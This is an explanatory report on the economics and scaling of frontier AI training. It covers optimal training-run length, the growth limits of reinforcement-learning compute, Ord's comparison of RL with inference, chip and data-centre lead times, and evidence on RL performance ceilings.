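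Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the author that developers don't plan around future chips and methods because these are too hard to predict. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training run by changing hardware partway through. The author was then more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that it would not in future, but still thought the model's limits on run length were plausible.

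Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded Epoch AI, later replied that the argument still gives "a compelling upper bound". As he understood it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. But he expected a limit of about a year to be roughly binding while chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

Because of competition, a limit on training time can hold even if no one calculates it. Sevilla and colleagues argued in 2022 that many laboratories start runs at different times, and that the most compute-intensive model released in any given quarter will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. The other laboratories fall behind, whatever their reasons for choosing a different length.

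How strongly competition limits training time depends on how much a laboratory loses by training for the wrong length of time. At the 2025 rates, a 12-month run would achieve 94% of the maximum effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the methods), while a two-year run would achieve 46%. A laboratory with twice as much money as its rivals could train for a year and easily stay ahead. Competition should therefore rule out runs of several years, but a developer is unlikely to fall behind because it trained for 12 months instead of nine.

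A developer that wants to reach a certain level of capability as early as possible faces the same limit as one that wants the best model by a certain date. This addresses another objection, that real developers rarely have a fixed deadline and may be happy to wait for a better model. In their 1999 paper, Gottbrath and colleagues assumed no deadline. They fixed the amount of work and looked for the start date that would finish it soonest. For any job large enough to justify waiting, the best run length was again 1/g, which gave them 26 months.

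### Chips that outlast the run

The basic model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run. In practice, a developer can use them afterwards to train another model or serve customers, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes much less money than the model implies. If the developer can rent any number of chips for any period, the trade-off disappears, and it should wait until the last possible moment and rent an enormous cluster, a point made in the 2023 test. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not apply to a developer that rents a small share of the available chips.

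The largest runs are different because nobody can rent a frontier cluster for a week at short notice. Runs also have a minimum serial time, so a developer can't fit an entire run into the final few days. Still, the objection suggests that the best length may be shorter than the formula implies.

A laboratory that already owns its cluster and does not plan to replace it does not benefit from better chips, but it can still gain by waiting for better software and using the cluster for other work in the meantime. At the 2025 rate of software progress, its best run length is 1/1.10 years, or about 11 months. This is only modestly longer than 8.6 months because software progress accounts for most of the gain from waiting.

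### Chips that arrive in jumps

The formula also assumes that chips improve smoothly, but manufacturers release new generations every year or two. According to Epoch AI, average performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Whether a developer gains by waiting can therefore depend on the date. Epoch AI's figures express each chip's performance per dollar as a multiple of an H100 at its 2025 price. Suppose a developer with a deadline at the end of June 2024 was considering H100s. H100s bought at the start of 2023 had a performance per dollar of 0.80 and could run for 18 months, for a total of 14.4. Six months later, the figure was 0.82 but only 12 months remained, for a total of 9.8. Waiting would have reduced the developer's compute by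 about a third.

If the deadline is instead the end of 2025, a six-month wait would have delivered 28% more compute. H100s bought in July 2024 scored 0.90, so 18 months of use gives 16.2. At the start of 2025, the developer could have bought GB200s, from the Blackwell generation, which scored 1.73, so 12 months of use gives 20.8.

The effect is smaller over a longer period because software keeps improving between chip generations. If software improves 3-fold a year, the best training length is 10.4 months when chips improve 6% a year and 6.7 months when they double every year. Sevilla and colleagues likewise expected jumps to shift the best length by no more than a few months.

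### Resuming from a checkpoint

The most serious objection is that a developer can stop the old run, load a checkpoint and continue with better methods instead of starting a new run. A commenter on *The longest training run* (2022) argued soon after publication that an existing run could benefit from upgrades nearly as much as a new one.

The model can be extended to allow for this. Let f be the combined rate of the improvements that require a fresh start, and m the rate of those that the developer can adopt mid-run. Each later month of the run is then more productive than the one before, and the same method of finding the maximum gives

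L = ln(1 + m/f) / m

When m is close to zero, this reduces to the original formula, 1/f. At the 2025 rates, if a developer buys its chips at the start and can adopt half of all software progress mid-run, measured on a logarithmic scale, the best length rises from 8.6 months to about 11. If it can adopt all software progress, the best length is about 17 months. As f approaches zero, the best length grows without limit, because starting early no longer prevents the developer from using later progress. Sevilla and colleagues did not consider this case, and the calculation assumes that upgrades work as well on an old model as on a new one.

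Another commenter pointed out that new chips usually differ from old ones in memory, connection speed and the number formats they handle well. The best shape for a model depends on these features, so an old model may leave part of a new chip unused. Some changes to number formats can also make an existing model unstable. A large change in hardware or software can therefore give a developer a reason to start again, and the new model then gets all the smaller improvements too.

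Some improvements are easier to adopt during a training run than others. A new architecture generally requires new weights, but better data can go into the next batch. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a technique called YaRN that lets a model trained mostly on short texts handle long ones after relatively little extra training. If much of the measured progress in software comes from data, as that post argues, the rate of progress from improvements that require starting over could be well below 3-fold a year, though nobody appears to have measured it.

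### RL on an ageing base model

An RL run is easier to upgrade while it is under way. The developer can replace the tasks, the programs that score them and even the algorithm between updates. New chips are also relatively easy to add, because a machine that generates rollouts needs only the current weights and enough memory to run them. Olmo 3.1 shows that a developer can resume RL after a release and still make progress.

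The developer can't easily replace the base model during an RL run. The base model's architecture determines how much compute each token of a rollout takes, and most of its knowledge comes from text collected before or during pretraining. More RL can improve how it uses that knowledge, but a newer base model may have more knowledge and generate each token with less compute.

As a rough illustration, suppose software progress of 30% a year requires a new base model, and the developer can adopt the rest of Epoch AI's 3-fold rate during the run. The extended formula then gives a best length of about 13 months, counted from the start of pretraining. If pretraining takes three months, about ten are left for RL, compared with five to six under the 8.6-month limit. The 30% figure is a guess, and none of the estimates of software progress isolates the rate for RL.

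OpenAI Five, an older RL project, suggests that upgrading a system during a run can work less well than starting again. OpenAI trained the system to play the video game Dota 2 while repeatedly changing its architecture and settings, then trained a new agent from scratch with the final design. A commenter on *The longest training run* noted that this second run, called Rerun, needed only 20% as much training as the original. The new agent won 98% of its games against the old one's final version. The comparison overstates the benefit of starting again, because OpenAI worked out the final design during the long first run and could not have started with it.

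Restarting takes even fewer resources for a language model, because the developer can return to the base model and repeat only the RL. The developer also keeps the tasks and scoring programs, and can use successful rollouts from the old model as worked examples for the new one. This makes it easier to abandon a long RL run and weakens the case for patching one indefinitely.

A lab with enough chips can pretrain its next base model while it continues RL on the current one. When the new base is ready, the lab must decide whether to move RL to it or keep training the old one. If new bases arrive every six months, RL on each will probably last about six months, unless the old model has gained so much from RL that the new one would need many months to catch up.

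## How much further can spending on reinforcement learning grow?

Developers could afford the early jumps in RL compute because RL was a small part of the cost of training. How long such growth can continue depends on RL's current share of that cost and on how fast total training compute is growing.

### Growth from a small base

Growth in RL compute has two sources, a larger total and a larger share of it:

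growth in RL compute = growth in total compute × (new share ÷ old share)

Suppose RL uses 5% of a training run's compute, total compute grows 4-fold a year, and the developer raises RL's share to 50% within a year. RL compute then grows 4 × (50 ÷ 5), or 40-fold, in that year. The table shows this developer's compute over three years, with the first run's total set to 100 units.

| Year | Total | Pretraining | RL | Growth in RL |
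|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 | – |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 40× |
| 2 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 4× |
| 3 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 4× |

Pretraining compute still doubles in the first year, so the developer doesn't have to cut anything to make the jump in RL. After that, shifting more compute to RL would gain little. Even a developer that gave up pretraining altogether would only double its RL compute once more.

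Capability gains shrink less than the drop from 40-fold to 4-fold growth in compute suggests. If scores rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, a 40-fold increase raises them by 1.6 times that amount and a 4-fold increase by 0.6 times. RL would then contribute a little over a third as much in the second year as in the first.

RL's share may not settle at half. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to small models and used it to compare 400 ways of splitting each budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. If the developer in the example stopped at 28%, its RL compute would grow 22-fold in the first year. But the best share was still rising at the largest budget compared, 10²¹ FLOP, which is about 100,000 times smaller than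 a frontier run.

A participant in the forum discussion *How well does RL scale* (2025) expected RL to get a larger share than such calculations give it, perhaps 70%. RL can teach skills that a model can't learn from existing text, and useful text may run out when training runs reach 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. With a 70% share, fast growth would last somewhat longer, but going from 50% to 70% multiplies RL's share by only 1.4.

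### Epoch AI's forecast and what followed

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used this argument to forecast when RL's fast growth would end. It took the growth rate from a chart OpenAI showed at the launch of o3, which plotted AIME scores against training compute. On that chart, o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. OpenAI didn't say what kind of compute the chart measured. Epoch AI concluded that it was RL compute, because a version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that were all the compute used to train it.

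It was harder to establish how much compute RL already used. Epoch AI estimated that the RL behind DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. The share reported for R1-Zero was only 3.75%, so even the best-documented case is very uncertain. RL took about 10²³ FLOP for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of pretraining, and less than 0.01% of pretraining for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Those two models were first trained to imitate reasoning written by other companies' models, so they are weak evidence of how much RL a laboratory needs to advance the frontier. The largest training runs at the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI judged that the RL for o1, and most likely o3, was still smaller than that, though probably not by many orders of magnitude.

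If RL kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest runs "perhaps within a year", and its growth would then fall to about 4-fold a year. If RL grew tenfold every four months while the largest runs grew 4-fold a year, it would take about ten months to close a hundredfold gap and 15 months to close a thousandfold one. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems, or spend more on experiments than on the final run.

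The timing has held up fairly well. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which RL compute was about as large as pretraining compute, though "compute" could mean either GPU-time or FLOP. In February 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled RL 20-fold on the same base model within a few months, and that post-training had used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

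Neither case shows whether RL spending caught up with pretraining at the leading laboratories. Cursor didn't disclose the size of its base model, and RL can easily catch up with a small pretraining run. In November 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite spending as much on RL as on pretraining but were probably close. Outside those companies, RL took only 17% of the compute in the pipeline that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured.

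Sustaining tenfold jumps also takes more than chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI couldn't have quickly scaled up post-training on its largest model, because that takes a lot of testing and high-quality data, and competitors left it little time for either.

Epoch AI also forecast that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL compute stopped growing so fast. There is no clear sign of this yet. Cursor reported that scores on its internal programming benchmark kept climbing throughout the 20-fold increase, and in April 2026 Dwarkesh Patel was puzzled that progress hadn't slowed. Epoch AI had allowed for this outcome, noting that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the earlier gains. RL compute at the leading laboratories may also have still been small enough to keep growing quickly.

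### Ord's comparison of RL and inference

A developer that can afford another tenfold increase in RL spending may still gain little from it. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the return on RL compute with the return on inference compute, more of which is used when a developer lets the model reason for longer before it answers.

Ord's main evidence was a pair of graphs from OpenAI's announcement of o1. One plotted AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other plotted it against inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale covering about a hundredfold range in each. The points lay roughly on straight lines, so the slope of each line gives the percentage points gained per tenfold increase in compute. Ord then checked the RL slope against the chart from the o3 launch, which used another version of AIME. The last column of the table is calculated from his readings.

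| Chart | What increased | By how much | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 announcement | Inference compute | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1 announcement | RL compute | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o3 launch | RL compute | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute or about 10,000 times more RL compute. Ten times more RL compute therefore raises the score about as much as three times more inference compute. Ord found this pattern when he compared o1 with o3, which reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens.

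He then compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, had estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so a gain comparable to one GPT generation would take six, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

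Ord accepts that RL was good value when developers spent little on it. If o1's RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining and o3's added 10%, then a tenfold increase in RL raised the total training cost by only about 9%. When RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. He estimated that developers had increased RL a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, would require a developer to replace each of those GPUs with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each.

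At fourfold growth a year, a millionfold increase would take ten years. In October 2025 Ord expected room for one more tenfold increase. By November, in the paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "a further 10x or 100x" before cheap RL scaling ended.

### How reliable are these figures?

The 10,000-fold figure depends on a few points read off charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises this objection and adds that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes. The missing numbers matter less, because Ord's paper reproduces a version with relative values that confirms the hundredfold range. But because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate. Taken literally, the o1 chart's slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute means that RL would have to grow about 4,300-fold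 to match the 100-fold increase in inference, compared with about 7,400-fold at the o3 chart's slope of 15.5 points.

Better methods could change the slope. Epoch AI points out that in the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the ScaleRL method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO did. The same improvement on OpenAI's chart would make RL compute as productive as inference compute. Those experiments were far smaller than the training of o1 and o3, so they show only that the slope depends on the method. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a minor expense, and it now has a strong reason to do so.

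Comparisons between released models are harder to interpret than curves from a single run, because a developer changes many things between releases. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI built o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, the same base model as o1. If so, differences in pretraining can't explain the gains, but changes in the training tasks, the algorithm or the test settings still could. Ord found that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its performance. That would fit a further tenfold increase in RL, but he had no independent figure for how much RL GPT-5 received, so the comparison adds almost nothing to his case.

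The millionfold figure is even weaker, because it multiplies one uncertain exchange rate by another. Ord had linked the poor returns to how little information RL provides per FLOP. In the *How well does RL scale* discussion, a commenter called Jacob replied that a constant disadvantage would shift the line sideways on a logarithmic axis without making it flatter. A flatter line requires RL to become less efficient as training proceeds.

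One reason it might is that rollouts get longer. In DeepSeek-R1's training, they grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If rollout length rises in proportion to the number of updates so far, total compute rises with the square of the number of updates. 100 times as much compute then allows only ten times as many updates, which alone would halve the slope. Ord agreed that his original explanation was not quite right, and thought that longer rollouts might account for much of the effect.

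Jacob also suspected that models were overfitting to small sets of tasks, which developers could fix by buying more and better tasks as compute became the larger expense. Ord estimated that the required increase in RL is the cube of the increase in pretraining. Jacob guessed that the gap between the two would be narrower, with a power of 1.5 to 2 instead of 3.

| Power | RL increase that matches 100× pretraining | Time needed at 4× a year |
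|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Jacob, low) | 1,000× | 5 years |
| 2 (Jacob, high) | 10,000× | 6.6 years |
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000× | 10 years |

A 100-fold increase in pretraining would itself take 3.3 years at that rate. Under Jacob's estimate, the increase in RL is therefore very expensive rather than impossible, but RL is still slower than pretraining for any gain that both could provide.

A different objection is that RL and inference are not interchangeable. Another participant in the discussion asked whether xAI could take Grok 4 as it was before RL, give it 100 times more inference, and get the performance of the finished model. It presumably could not, because extra reasoning stops helping at some point, and RL raises the level at which it stops. Epoch AI notes that RL enables models to do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's. Ord's exchange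 rate applies only to scores that a model can reach with either more RL or more inference. It doesn't measure the value of new abilities, which are the main reason to do more RL.

Ord agreed that the ceiling is higher, but replied that models mostly reach it by reasoning for longer. In his comparison of two Claude models, RL made it productive to use chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, and the longer chains accounted for most of the improvement. A developer therefore pays for RL in training and again every time a customer uses the model.

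### Cheaper inference and reused rollouts

The cost of running trained models affects how much RL a developer can afford, since customers eventually pay for both. Ord doubted that they would pay enough. Many consumers spend about $1 a day on AI, and he thought $10 a day was near the limit for most people. A 1,000-fold increase in inference at constant prices would cost $1,000 a day. His critic in the discussion replied that models that can do longer tasks are worth more. This argument is more convincing for businesses than for consumers. A company might well pay 100 times as much for finished software as for a short answer, and Ord conceded that programming could be an exception.

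Prices are also falling. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold over the eight months, equivalent to 5-fold a year. If the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range continued, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later.

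Some of this decline may be an illusion. Developers make cheap models partly by training them to imitate expensive ones, and Epoch AI warns that models trained this way do better on benchmarks than in other uses. Models below a certain size also probably can't work well on their own, however good the model they imitate. Falling prices address only the complaint about inference. They don't make an hour of RL more productive, except where the same improvements make rollouts cheaper to generate.

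Successful rollouts can also serve as training examples for the next model. If the old model reasoned at length to produce them, the new one may learn to reach the same answers in fewer tokens, and its RL run then starts from a higher level of performance. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests that xAI did something like this for Grok 3, whose non-reasoning version was unusually good at AIME problems.

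Reuse lets spending on RL accumulate across generations, which Ord's comparison of single runs leaves out. It is unclear how much can accumulate this way. The method depends on problems whose answers a program can check, and nobody has published evidence that it works at the scale of a full pretraining run.

### Chips, lead times and budgets

When RL's share of training stops rising, a laboratory can still increase two other shares. It can move chips to training from experiments and from serving customers, and it can obtain a larger share of the world's AI chips. Both allow faster growth for a while, but these shares eventually stop rising for the same reason as RL's share of training.

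OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while the world's stock of AI compute grew about 3-fold in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and those growth rates continued, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Well before then, either the laboratories' growth would have to slow or the industry's would have to speed up. To sustain 4-fold growth, the industry would need to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

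Larger orders also take longer to fill. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long projects at different levels of investment take, from planning the project to using the result.

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
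| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the wait for returns. This slows growth because investors prefer to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend in spending would suggest. It still expected training compute to grow 5-fold a year for another year or two, as laboratories moved more of their chips to training.

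Lead times can be shorter than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Spending had also not slowed by 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the previous year's amount, whereas Epoch AI had assumed 2.2-fold yearly growth. But late deliveries are already affecting budgets. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft still expected to spend $720–740 billion together that year.

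Money may become the tighter constraint. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that those four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large AI cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. The bank itself estimates that such companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

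That would be about 1.6 times the 2026 figure, if the two cover roughly the same companies. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year, the compute bought each year would grow about 2.4-fold. At that rate, a laboratory would take two years and eight months to increase its RL compute tenfold, which OpenAI did in four months between o1 and o3.

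## Does a model stop improving if reinforcement learning continues?

Scores in a reinforcement learning run typically rise fast and then slow down. Researchers disagree about whether they eventually stop rising and, if so, why.

### The S-shaped curve

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes the progress of a run with this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

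C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours. R(C) is the pass rate, the share of attempts the model gets right on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of its training. R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the performance ceiling, so A − R₀ is the most the model can gain. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and the researchers treat it as a measure of efficiency.

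For the settings of the longest run, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. After C GPU-hours, the model has made 1/(1 + (10,909/C)^1.70) of its attainable gain, whatever its starting score. At 100,000 GPU-hours, (10,909/C)^1.70 is 0.023, so the share is 1/1.023, or 97.7%.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
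| 100,000 | 97.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% |

Increasing training from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours produces about half of the total gain. Increasing it from 100,000 to 1,000,000 produces about 2% of the total, which would raise the pass rate by only 1.4 percentage points even if the model had started from a score of zero.

The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continuing the run to 100,000. The scores stayed close to the prediction. A run on the larger Llama 4 Scout model also followed the curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours, up to 45,000. The usual setup had 80 GPUs, which would take 52 days to reach 100,000 GPU-hours, though the longest run may have used more GPUs.

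This is good evidence that the curve had nearly flattened, but the estimated ceiling depends on the formula. The researchers also tried a power law, the usual formula for pretraining. When they fitted it to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, a perfect score. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the estimate fell to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 for both ranges.

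Early results may not reveal a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two versions of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model for 200 updates. They fitted the results with both an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, the pattern Ord read off OpenAI's charts. Both matched almost perfectly. The team then continued to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling. The version also trained on programming flattened on several tests, as the S-shaped curve predicted. A short stretch of an S-shaped curve looks straight, so it is hard to tell from steady gains how close the ceiling is.

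### What raises the ceiling

The ScaleRL study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers compared design choices one at a time, combined the best into ScaleRL, and then removed each component in turn in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. When they repeated the same run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015, so they used a margin of error of 0.02.

The table shows how some changes affected the fitted curve. The default run trained a model with 8 billion weights on 768 rollouts per update, each up to about 14,000 tokens long.

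| Change from the default | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 512 rollouts per update | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer rollouts raise the performance ceiling but slow early progress. According to the fitted curves, the default run makes 93% of its attainable gain within 10,000 GPU-hours, while the run with long rollouts makes only 44%. A developer that compared the two in a short test could easily pick the default run, which has the lower ceiling. The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

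In an early version of the method, computing the network's last layer in a more precise number format raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing the mismatch between the machines that generate rollouts and those that compute updates. The choice of loss function, which turns scores into changes to the weights, also moved the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average and normalise the scores, mainly affected how quickly the model improved.

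But when the researchers removed one component at a time from the finished method, the ceiling barely changed, even when they removed the more precise format. So some low ceilings seem to come from problems that any of several changes can fix. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) likewise lists loss design among the choices that mainly affect speed. It attributes changes in the ceiling to factors such as the training data and the quality of the checker, neither of which the ScaleRL study examined in depth.

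In slides on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the researchers concluded that training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low performance ceiling.

### Pretraining and the ceiling

The base model also affects the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the source of the earlier estimate that RL should get 28% of compute, used models that play chess. The models first learned to predict moves from human games, then imitated examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then were trained with RL on chess puzzles. A rollout scored 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

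The researchers fitted a ceiling to each of ten RL runs on models with 20 million weights and different amounts of pretraining. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. Models that were better at predicting moves in unseen games had higher ceilings, and a straight line through the ten points accounted for 90% of the variation. The rank correlation was weaker, at 0.73 in absolute value, so a few widely spaced runs may account for much of the fit.

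The result is a weak guide to the ceiling of a frontier model. The chess models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens and 1/400 as many weights as the smaller ScaleRL model. The researchers couldn't fit ceilings for their own larger models because none of those runs lasted long enough for performance to level off. They estimated that measuring those ceilings would take about ten times as much RL compute per run.

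The researchers also checked part of the pattern in text, using a model with 1 billion weights. They saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then trained each on mathematics with RL. Versions with more pretraining improved faster and scored higher after the same amount of RL. This supports the idea that better pretraining makes RL more productive, but the researchers did not estimate performance ceilings in that experiment. The chess result is best taken as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size.

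### Training past a plateau

Nvidia's ProRL project tested how much RL could improve a small model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes part of this work, on a model with 1.5 billion weights that could already reason step by step. The team trained it on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 H100s.

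Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain was superficial, because the original model often gave its answers in a format the checker didn't accept.

The team trained the model in eight stages and intervened whenever progress stalled or scores fell. When the researchers extended the first stage without changes, scores on programming contest problems dropped sharply. Resetting part of the training setup restored progress. Later they added instruction-following tasks, penalised answers that never ended, doubled the rollouts per problem from 16 to 32, and finally doubled the length limit. The last change brought only marginal gains on hard mathematics but larger gains elsewhere.

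A later version of ProRL levelled off after 3,000 updates. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. Mathematics scores started rising again, whereas they fell when training continued with 16 rollouts.

With few rollouts, training rarely includes the model's unusual successes. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including a correct one, while 512 have a 99.4% chance. Liu and colleagues also note that each update shifts probability among all possible next tokens, so good tokens that the model didn't try can become less likely. With more rollouts, fewer good tokens go untried.

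The ScaleRL researchers, by contrast, found little difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem when the total batch stayed the same. Both results can be right, because 512 rollouts is far outside that range and the Nvidia model had already levelled off. Liu and colleagues concluded that some apparent limits of RL come from the design of the algorithm. Their experiment supports this for one small model, but it doesn't show how long the new gains would last.

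### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If RL only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, the model will eventually have no abilities left to improve. If RL can add abilities, a longer run could keep improving the model as long as the developer supplies suitable tasks.

Researchers try to tell these apart with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while Pass@N with a large N indicates which problems the model can solve at all. According to Cheng and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and others found that RL improved results for small N, but that the original model solved more problems when N was large. This suggests that RL had made the model more reliable on a narrower range of problems. The original ProRL study, however, reported that prolonged training widened the range.

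Cheng and colleagues found that RL can either lower or raise Pass@1024. In mathematics, it usually raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024. On BoxNet, a task that the Qwen model rarely solved at first, RL on mathematics raised Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in Pass@1024 on a programming test. These runs lasted only 200 updates, so they don't show what prolonged training would do.

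The team also compared the strategies used in 16 answers per question from the model before RL and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's answers to that question. For example, on one programming question the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers.

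The original model may be able to use a strategy that doesn't appear in 16 of its answers. Even a rise in Pass@1024 doesn't prove that RL created an ability. If a model uses a strategy that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 10% chance of solving the problem that way in 1,024 attempts. If RL makes the strategy ten times as likely, the chance rises to about 64%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting probability among existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves.

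In the chess experiments, researchers can calculate the probability the model gives every legal move, so they can examine the effect of RL more closely. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also reinforced wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, which helps explain why *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found little improvement in Pass@16 for the larger models.

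Whether RL teaches new strategies or only makes existing ones more reliable may matter less than it seems for how long training remains useful. A strategy that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is useless in practice, so making it reliable gives users something they didn't have before. It can also allow the model to start earning rewards on harder problems that it previously had almost no chance of solving. The argument that pretraining sets a limit is strongest for problems the model never solves, since RL then has no success to reinforce.

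### Why progress flattens and how to restart it

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, distinguishes between saturation and collapse. In a saturated run, the model still gets some answers right and some wrong, but its average score has stopped rising because it has learned nearly all it can from the tasks. In a collapsed run, the rollouts for each task become all right or all wrong early on, so the model stops learning while it still has room to improve. The guide recommends ending a saturated run, because changing its settings mostly adds noise. However, the BroRL result shows that a run that looks saturated with 16 rollouts per problem may still improve with 512, so it can be a mistake to end one too quickly.

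ScaleRL leaves a task out of the update when every rollout gets the same score, whether they all succeed or all fail. It also permanently drops tasks once the model solves them at least 90% of the time. This saves compute but doesn't give the model anything new to learn, so the developer eventually has to replace solved tasks with harder ones. For tasks the model always fails, the developer can use more rollouts or start with easier versions.

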